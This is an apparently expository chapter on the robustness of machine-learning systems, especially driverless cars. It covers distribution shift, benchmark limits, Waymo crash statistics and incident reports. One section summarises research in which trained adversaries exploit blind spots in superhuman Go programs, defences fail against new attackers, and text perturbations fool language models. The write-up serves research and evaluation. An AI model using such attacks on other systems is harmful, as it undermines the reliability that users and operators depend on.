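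Part of this difference comes from comparing older designs with newer ones. Where published figures existed, Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary versions of the same design. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (41 networks) and 8.5 on ImageNet (30 networks). These averages are approximate because they combine results from different laboratories and training recipes, but Mądry and his co-authors found the same 7.9-point drop when they trained one CIFAR-10 design both ways.

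Adversarial training is a poor choice for a car company unless attacks are common, because the detector makes more mistakes on ordinary streets and the benefit applies to deliberate changes of a few brightness steps. It would be more useful if it also helped with snow or a new camera. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of transfer with 204 ImageNet networks and found that robustness to artificial changes usually brought little or no robustness to new real photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a related theoretical point, that a guarantee may need a threat model that natural shift does not imply.

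### New photographs of the same things

The simplest natural shift is a second test set, collected in the same way as the first. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures from the same photo-sharing site, followed the original instructions as closely as they could and had people check the labels. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet pictures than on the old ones, about as much as the field had gained in five years. On a new CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points.

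The networks ranked almost the same on the new ImageNet pictures as on the old ones, and a network that was one percentage point more accurate on the old pictures was on average about 1.1 points more accurate on the new ones. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set over the years, because the newest networks should then have lost the most accuracy.

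*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a more mundane cause for most of the drop. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets by how many annotators agreed that a picture showed its label. With only a handful of annotators per picture, some doubtful pictures got high scores by luck. The new pool of candidates contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did, so more of them were selected, and the new test was harder than intended. After correcting for this, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Even a team trying to replicate a test set faithfully can therefore introduce, without noticing, a change that lowers accuracy by about eight points.

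The regular pattern in the results held up better than the size of the drop. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy before and after a shift for a large number of models, on everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife cameras. If each accuracy $p$ is converted to $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the scale that also appears in randomised smoothing, the points for different models lie close to a straight line:

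$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{after}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{before}}) + b.$$

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = -0.35$, a network with 76% accuracy before the shift would have about 64% after it, and one with 90% would have about 82%. Changes in network design, size and training method moved models along the line but rarely off it.

This is close to what the company with the Phoenix detector wants. If it labels enough snowy images to test a few detectors, it can fit the line and predict the next one's performance on snow from Phoenix data alone. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that even these labels are often unnecessary. When accuracies follow a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree tends to follow the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

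The line is an observed pattern that need not always hold, so the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation still apply. In the earlier brightness example, agreement would predict excellent accuracy for a detector that misses every pedestrian in the snow.

There are also real exceptions. Miller and his co-authors found only a weak relation for some artificial distortions, such as random pixel noise, and for a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, where networks that did equally well on familiar hospitals differed widely on a new one. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained more varied networks on such data and sometimes found that the networks that did better before the shift did worse after it. If the same happened with driving data, a company that chose its detector by accuracy in Phoenix would reject the one that works best in Minneapolis.

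*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular test sets may have hidden this problem. Suppose some networks rely on a misleading clue, such as the colour of the digits in the test of invariant risk minimisation. The clue raises their accuracy before the shift and lowers it afterwards, so their results should fall off the line on a test set that can expose such networks. If the results stay on the line, the shift may not have reversed any clue that the networks use.

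### Where CLIP's robustness came from

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP networks were well above the line. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, and they could then classify photographs by comparing them with short descriptions. The largest had 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet's own labels. Its accuracy was 60.2% on sketches of the same objects, compared with the standard network's 25.2%, and 72.3% on household objects photographed from odd angles, compared with 32.6%.

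CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions for about 460,000 ImageNet pictures and trained a network on them with CLIP's method. This network was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same accuracy. They also trained networks without captions on a more varied collection of pictures from the web, and these had the same extra robustness as CLIP-style networks trained on that collection. The variety of the pictures accounted for nearly all of CLIP's extra robustness, while language, the training objective and the number of pictures contributed little.

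This leaves open whether CLIP had learned to cope with unfamiliar kinds of picture or had just seen more kinds. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They sorted a web-scale image collection into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on the natural photographs only. Much of the advantage on drawings disappeared, so it had come largely from seeing drawings in training.

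A test set no longer tests unfamiliar conditions once the training data contain similar pictures. *LAION-C* (2025), by Li, Klein and colleagues, therefore introduced six kinds of distortion that are unlikely to appear in web pictures, and tested both networks and people in a laboratory. Many current models struggled with the distortions, but the best networks matched or beat the best human observers. In the previous decade of experiments, people had usually done better. Networks can therefore be as robust as people to distortions chosen in advance, but they remain far more fragile when someone searches for a change that will fool them.

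The Phoenix company can draw practical guidance from these results that no theorem provided. Training on pictures of snow will probably help more in Minneapolis than a cleverer training method, and pictures of hail, fog and low sun will help with those conditions. The results give little reason to expect good performance in conditions that are missing from the data altogether.

### Opponents that look for a weakness

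Image tests measure single answers, whereas a program playing Go makes hundreds of decisions in a row, each of which changes what it faces next. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

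The attacking program is a weak player that human amateurs beat easily. It wins by steering the game into a rare type of position that KataGo misjudges. The same play also beat other superhuman Go programs, and a strong human amateur who had studied it won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. Millions of games of self-play made KataGo's average performance excellent but did not remove the weakness, because strong players hardly ever produce such positions.

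*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. All three helped against known attacks, but each failed when the researchers trained a new attacker against the defended program.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions of the known type | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
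| A different network design (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. After retraining, the program could handle particular positions but had not learned the general idea that a human beginner grasps after one explanation. The second defence is adversarial training as Mądry and his co-authors formulated it, but the inner maximum now ranges over everything an opponent might do in a whole game. With images, a few gradient steps come close to the worst case, whereas each round of training in Go covers only the opponents found so far.

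Go should be an easy case for defenders, because the rules are fixed, the whole board is visible and the programs have a large margin of skill. But it is also an unusually hostile setting, since other drivers do not practise for weeks against a frozen copy of a car's software. The experiment is therefore better evidence that excellent average performance can hide weaknesses than of how often a car will fail.

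*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger language models are more robust, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. It measured how often deliberate changes to a text made a model misclassify it. Without training against attacks, larger models were not consistently more robust. With such training, they needed fewer examples than smaller ones but more computing power to reach the same robustness. In all the models tested, doubling computing power helped the attacker more than the defender. The trends suggest that the defender might eventually gain the advantage at larger sizes, but the experiments did not include models that large.

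### Driving on recordings and driving in a loop

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, published the largest scaling experiment on driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a family of networks on 500,000 hours of driving. Each network uses the recent positions of all road users to predict how everyone will move and to plan the car's own path. The prediction error fell as a power law of the amount of computation used in training, as it does for language models. The best way to use more computation was to increase the number of parameters about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data, on a logarithmic scale. If computation is proportional to the product of the two, ten times as much computation is best used on about four times the parameters and two and a half times the data.

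The most important result for robustness is that larger Waymo networks did better in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the network's plan with a recording of what a driver did. Mistakes have no consequences, because the next frame of the recording is the same whatever the network plans. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and the network has to deal with the result.

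This supports the view that driverless cars lagged partly because their makers could not run large models in a car. But the measures are averages over simulated drives, and the power law does not show how fast the rarest failures disappear. Waymo also used its own data and simulator, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

In other experiments the two kinds of test disagree. Bench2Drive (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains different driving systems on the same recordings from the CARLA simulator, then tests them by having them drive 220 short routes. Each route contains one of 44 types of difficult situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out. The open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the expert's.

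| System | Open-loop error | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 16% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 15% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 31% |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 30% |
| TCP, without an expert's internal signals in training | 1.96 m | 20% |
| AD-MLP, which sees no images | 3.64 m | 0% |

The open-loop score identifies the system that drives without seeing its surroundings, but it does not reliably predict how well the others drive. UniAD's plans deviate from the expert's by less than half as much as TCP's do, yet TCP completes nearly twice as many routes. Some of TCP's advantage comes from extra training signals, but it still completes more routes than UniAD without them.

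The theory of imitation learning explains how this can happen. A planner that is 20 cm off in a random direction each time and one that always drifts 20 cm towards the kerb have the same open-loop error, but only the second ends up in situations that the recordings lack. Waymo's result is consistent with this, because its networks share one design and one training method, and among such networks a better fit to the recordings may well go with better driving. When planners differ in design or training method, the kind of error matters as well as its size.

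*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method meant to provide most of the benefit of closed-loop testing with fewer resources. It starts with real recordings, generates extra camera views from positions slightly off the recorded path, where a planner's own mistakes might have taken it, and tests how well the planner copes from there. The resulting scores explained about 80% of the variation between planners in a full closed-loop simulation, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop score. This is useful for a company that has to compare hundreds of versions of its software, but the method still approximates results from a simulator, not from real driving.

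### Who picks the disturbance

In all of these experiments, the researchers' choices determined the disturbance. The CIFAR-10 attacker may change each pixel value by up to eight steps, and the designers of Bench2Drive chose 44 types of situation. The researchers who re-collected ImageNet wanted no disturbance at all, but their choice of pictures introduced one. Robustness to one disturbance has repeatedly failed to carry over to another, so a good score is evidence of robustness to the chosen disturbance and others closely related to it.

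Scores are also hard to convert into failures per mile. If a planner completed all 220 Bench2Drive routes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate on similar routes would still be 1.4%. Converting that rate to failures per mile requires knowing how often such situations occur on real roads, which the benchmark was not designed to measure.

The image tests also have no feedback loop, and they score each picture separately. A detector that misses every pedestrian in a quarter of the frames could get the same 75% accuracy as one that misses the same quarter of the pedestrians in every frame, but only with the first could the car still detect each pedestrian in another frame and brake.

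## Crash statistics of driverless fleets

Crash records from driverless fleets on public roads give a direct measure of failures per mile, which benchmarks do not. Waymo's cars have driven far enough to settle some comparisons with human drivers, but deaths are so rare that the comparison of death rates is still open. Nobody can be sure that a good record will continue in a new city.

### The rule of three

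Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and one crash does not affect the chance of another. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a fatal crash is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. If the fleet has such a clean record, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

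By the rule of three, a fleet that has driven 30 million miles without a fatal crash could still have a true fatal crash rate as high as one per 10 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the same reasoning to ask how far a fleet would have to drive to match human drivers. This is the work that Schneier cites on the difficulty of testing. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need

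$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

Even then, the fleet would only have shown that it is probably no worse than human drivers. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. If the rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% lower injury rate.

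*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small for the estimate of 11 billion miles, because a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance. But for a fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, the same formula would require only 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed by a fleet with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, which is still far less than the 11 billion needed to show that a slightly safer fleet is better than human drivers.

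Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that aerospace researchers reached the same conclusion almost 25 years before Kalra and Paddock. He thinks the calculation is still correct and that mileage alone cannot prove such low failure rates within a reasonable time.

### What 271 million miles show about deaths

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles without a human driver in the car. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo (2026) put its pace that month at more than 4 million miles a week. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* mentions a 2026 recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles, which gives a rough idea of the fleet's size.

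The total is close to 275 million miles. In the Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles or so and adds that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a traffic-safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this death rate is higher than that of American drivers, who average about one death per 80 million miles.

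Two fatal crashes are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate runs from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, which includes rates far below and far above the human average.

Raifman's comparison also mixes two units. The human figure is deaths divided by the miles of all vehicles, whereas the Waymo figure includes every fatal crash that involved a Waymo. If two cars collide and one person dies, the human figure includes one death over the miles of both cars, but a driverless company would record a fatal crash whichever car was its own. Data from a study of four of Waymo's cities, discussed below, allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on roads other than motorways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have been involved in about 2.8 fatal crashes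 in 127 million miles.

The rule of three extends to records with a few events. The 3 becomes 4.7 with one event, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
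| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

If Waymo still had only two fatal crashes by June 2026, its mileage would fall just short of the 286 million miles needed on the fairer measure. The number of fatal crashes cannot be much higher by Waymo's own count, which includes only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death. With three fatal crashes, the upper bound on the rate would be 2.9 per 100 million miles, about 30% above the human rate. The record makes it unlikely that Waymo's cars are much deadlier than human drivers, but does not prove that they are less deadly.

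Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need another eight years.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are common enough to give a much firmer result. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, a reduction of 95%. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction in serious crashes is at least 85%, even allowing for chance in a count of three.

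Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires from operators of automated vehicles. It builds the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding motorways and vehicles other than passenger cars. Crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its own cars drive most.

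Waymo also corrects the human injury crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or for crashes in which an airbag deploys, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. The conclusion that there is a benefit therefore does not depend on the correction.

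The benefit differs greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. A car can avoid running into others by keeping its distance, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

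### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made a separate comparison using the same federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024. It appears in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. The researchers read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

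After removing duplicates from the raw reports, the researchers had 977 incidents from all companies. They excluded about a quarter because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the event was not really a crash, such as a parking-gate arm touching the car. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be reportable or possibly reportable. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

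The results by city differ from Waymo's. The table gives crashes per million miles, with Waymo's rate before the human rate.

| Area | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 (−71%) | 1.10 and 4.63 (−76%) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 (−90%) | 1.56 and 2.40 (−35%) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 (−65%) | 1.16 and 4.01 (−71%) |
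| Austin | 0.52 and 3.25 (−84%) | 3.60 and 3.48 (+3%) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 and 6.44 (−87%) | No driverless miles in the study |
| All | 0.67 and 3.77 (−82%) | 1.28 and 4.06 (−68%) |

The Austin result rests on two crashes in about half a million miles, so it means very little. San Francisco has the largest reduction in one analysis and a fairly small one in the other. The columns count different kinds of crash, but that explains only part of the difference. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 per million miles in San Francisco, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.5 in that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most.

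Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, since its cars drove mostly in the city itself during those years. But the benchmark can change by a factor of five, so we should also test the conclusion under assumptions unfavourable to Waymo. Even with injuries that nobody reported to the police included, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 55% lower than the uncorrected human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found across their four cities.

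### Objections to the comparison

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on a subjective judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. Driverless Waymos had 372 incidents in the cleaned reports. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate, but many were contacts so slight that no driver would have called the police. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 were reportable. That is more than three times as many as the IIHS researchers found, even though they counted every doubtful case as reportable. Counting only the clear cases leaves 25 crashes, a rate 88% below the human one.

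Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, also told Zipper that comparing Waymo with ordinary human driving was unfair because Waymo had driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both analyses exclude motorways from the human figures, which removes the largest mismatch. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo may simply have done a larger share of its driving on slow roads. The researchers could not adjust for this because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these cities.

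Waymo's injury statistics also look better because its cars travel empty much of the time, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 happened with nobody in the Waymo, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

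The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as old cars without modern safety equipment. Teoh and colleagues therefore caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe". A comparison with newer cars is easier to test, and Waymo cites its study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than those for the general population and 90% lower than those for cars from 2018 to 2021.

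Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in unusual situations, so the crash rates describe the cars and the staff together and do not measure how well the software would do alone. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety claims should include information about this support. Waymo responds that an outside audit found its practices in line with industry standards.

No such comparison is possible for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that closed in 2024, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS study's reportable category but published no usable mileage, so its crash rate cannot be calculated. Even Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, and outsiders cannot fully check it.

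Piper (2026), replying to Zipper in the online magazine The Argument, accepts that driverless cars make some mistakes that humans would not. She argues that the frequency of these mistakes must be weighed against how often the cars avoid human mistakes, and concludes that Waymos endanger people 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do. The evidence supports her on injuries in the places where Waymo drives, but the average crash rate doesn't identify the situations in which the cars make mistakes that humans would not.

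### Situations that nobody has met yet

A fleet with a good average may still meet situations that it has never encountered. How quickly experience reduces this risk depends on how common the rare situations are. Suppose we number the types of situation from the most to the least common, and type $k$ has probability

$$p_k = \frac{c}{k^2}, \qquad c = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61,$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. After $n$ situations, the fleet has probably met type $k$ if the expected number of encounters, $np_k$, is above 1. This holds for types up to about $k = \sqrt{cn}$. The types beyond that have a combined probability of about

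$$\sum_{k > \sqrt{cn}} \frac{c}{k^2} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{cn}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}.$$

A more careful calculation, which allows for chance in which types have appeared so far, gives $0.69/\sqrt{n}$. After a million situations, the probability that the next one is of a new type is about 1 in 1,450. Reducing that probability tenfold, to 1 in 14,500, takes a hundred million situations, and therefore a hundred times the mileage.

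The mileage needed to make meeting a new type ten times less likely depends heavily on the exponent. It is 32 times the current mileage if frequencies fall as $1/k^3$, and a thousand times if they fall as $1/k^{1.5}$. If the number of types is limited and none is extremely rare, the chance of meeting a new one eventually falls exponentially with mileage.

A company can estimate this chance without knowing the frequencies. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

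$$\frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Type $k$ occurs exactly once in $n$ situations with probability $np_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, which is exactly the chance that a situation is of a type absent from the $n-1$ before it. If a fleet has recorded a million situations and 700 types occurred only once, the chance of a new type next time is about 0.07%.

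The estimate's weakness is that it depends on how types are defined. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 groups. If those were the types, each would have occurred many times, $N_1$ would be zero and the estimate would be zero, implying that nothing new can happen. If every distinct camera image were a type, almost all would occur once and the estimate would be close to 1. A useful estimate needs a classification in which a car that copes with one example of a type will probably cope with the next, and no company has published counts based on such a classification.

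Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that if surprises are numerous and each is very rare, developers cannot make a car safe just by driving it and fixing the failures they find. The car would also have to recognise new situations and handle them cautiously. The conclusion follows mathematically from the assumption about surprises, but public field data neither confirm nor refute that assumption. Waymo's crash rates are a poor test of it because nearly half of the company's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. In the IIHS study, another vehicle ran into the Waymo in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle crashes of this kind where the researchers identified the striking vehicle.

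There is also some evidence that rare situations are only part of the problem. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of accidents and cases where the automation gives up control happen in situations that are routine for humans. This was a rough figure given in an interview, and a scene that looks routine to a person may be unusual to a network. But it suggests that a car can fail in situations its maker would have listed as familiar. A car can also avoid a crash in a new situation if it slows down or asks its remote staff for help.

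### Making rare events common in a simulator

A company that cannot wait for rare events on the road can make them happen more often in a simulator. Importance sampling corrects for the exaggeration afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a traffic situation $x$ on real roads and $q(x)$ is its probability in the simulator, then

$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_x p(x)\,C(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x),$$

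where $C(x)$ is the probability that the car crashes in that situation. The company runs the simulator with the probabilities $q$ and multiplies each crash by the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. The simulator has to include every situation in which a crash can occur, or the formula leaves those crashes out.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of those cases. The overall risk is one in a million per encounter. Measuring it to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes, and therefore 100 million ordinary simulated encounters. If the company makes half of all encounters sharp cut-ins, one encounter in 200 ends in a crash, and 20,000 encounters are enough. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000, so the estimate is

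$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000}}{20{,}000} = \text{one in a million}.$$

The simulator has done the job with 5,000 times fewer encounters.

This method works well only if the company has guessed correctly where the danger is. Suppose ordinary encounters without a cut-in also cause one crash in a million, so the true risk is two in a million. Of the 20,000 simulated encounters, 10,000 are ordinary, and there is a 99% chance that none of these ends in a crash. The company then estimates the risk at half its true value. In the other 1% of tests, a single ordinary crash, with a weight of about 2, makes the estimate around fifty times too high. The method is correct on average, but almost every test underestimates the risk.

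Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues used a learned version of this method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these mattered most, then weighted the results to recover the crash rate in normal traffic. To make the training practical, they removed uneventful moments from the data and linked the critical ones together. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. Because the other vehicles were simulated, the test measured the car's decisions better than its ability to see other vehicles.

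In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng explain that the same problem makes learning from ordinary driving inefficient, because almost none of the data contains a dangerous event. If one moment in a million is dangerous, a batch of 1,000 training examples contains such a moment about once in a thousand batches. The other batches add random variation to the training signal without giving the system a dangerous event to learn from. As a car becomes safer, its failures become rarer, so the developer needs more data for the next improvement.

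Both uses require a realistic simulator. If sharp cut-ins really happen once in 2,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000, the estimate in the example is five times too low, however many encounters the company simulates. The simulated drivers also have to react to the car as real ones would, and the simulator has to include snow to reveal failures that happen in it.

Waymo avoided some of this guesswork by reconstructing real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars avoid fatal mistakes that humans make, but crashes between human drivers can't show the mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

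### New software and new cities

Companies often update their software, and Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update may invalidate the experience gained with earlier versions. He told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes. Waymo instead pools the miles driven by all its versions, partly because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group, and relies on separate tests before each release.

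If the mileage count restarts with each new software version, the time needed to show that the version has a lower crash rate than human drivers depends on the kind of crash. At 4 million miles a week, about 15 injury crashes would be expected each week at the human benchmark rate, and about 3 at Waymo's average rate. One week with 3 injury crashes would be enough to show that the new version has a lower injury rate than human drivers. Showing the same for serious crashes would take about 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks. For fatal crashes, it would take 136 million miles without one, or eight months. A flaw that seldom causes injuries but is likely to kill when it does could therefore go undetected until well after the next update.

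Moving to another city raises the same difficulty. Waymo's injury crash rates are fairly similar across its five areas, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, although the human benchmarks vary more than threefold. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said of an earlier set of these results that the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. In Atlanta, the newest of the five areas, the reduction in injury crashes is already statistically significant, but the reported 100% reduction in serious crashes is not. Human drivers would have averaged only about two serious crashes over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

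This is good evidence that Waymo's past expansions preserved its safety record, but Waymo chose the cities and decided when to enter them. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations. None of the five areas gets much snow, as Waymo points out, so the record contains almost no miles on snowy streets. For Minneapolis in January, $n$ is close to zero, so the rule of three gives no useful bound.

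## Case reports of driverless failures

Crash rates measure how often driverless cars crash, but not why. Incident reports from regulators, investigators and the companies sometimes give the cause. Readers can also use them to work out which part of a robustness claim was wrong: the system, the property, the disturbance set or the quantifier.

### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must generally stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, passing near the children getting off and then past the stop arm on the other side.

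Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car set off again.

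The disturbance was therefore a change to the system itself. The old features had not caused this behaviour when combined with the old predictions, so the previous release's record with school buses was no longer good evidence about the new one. Koopman tells companies to reset the odometer after this kind of change. The two properties, staying stopped and not obstructing a bus, could also conflict, and the software sometimes prioritised the wrong one.

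Waymo's engineers found the software fault in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes of school buses. By 17 November, all 3,067 affected vehicles had corrected software. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after the update. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

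At least one of the later violations happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that on 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four vehicles with human drivers had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo.

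This time the known mistake happened outside the car. Stopping and requesting help is a sensible response to an unclear scene, but the car's safety then depends on the answer it receives. A robustness claim about the software alone would not cover the part of the system that failed.

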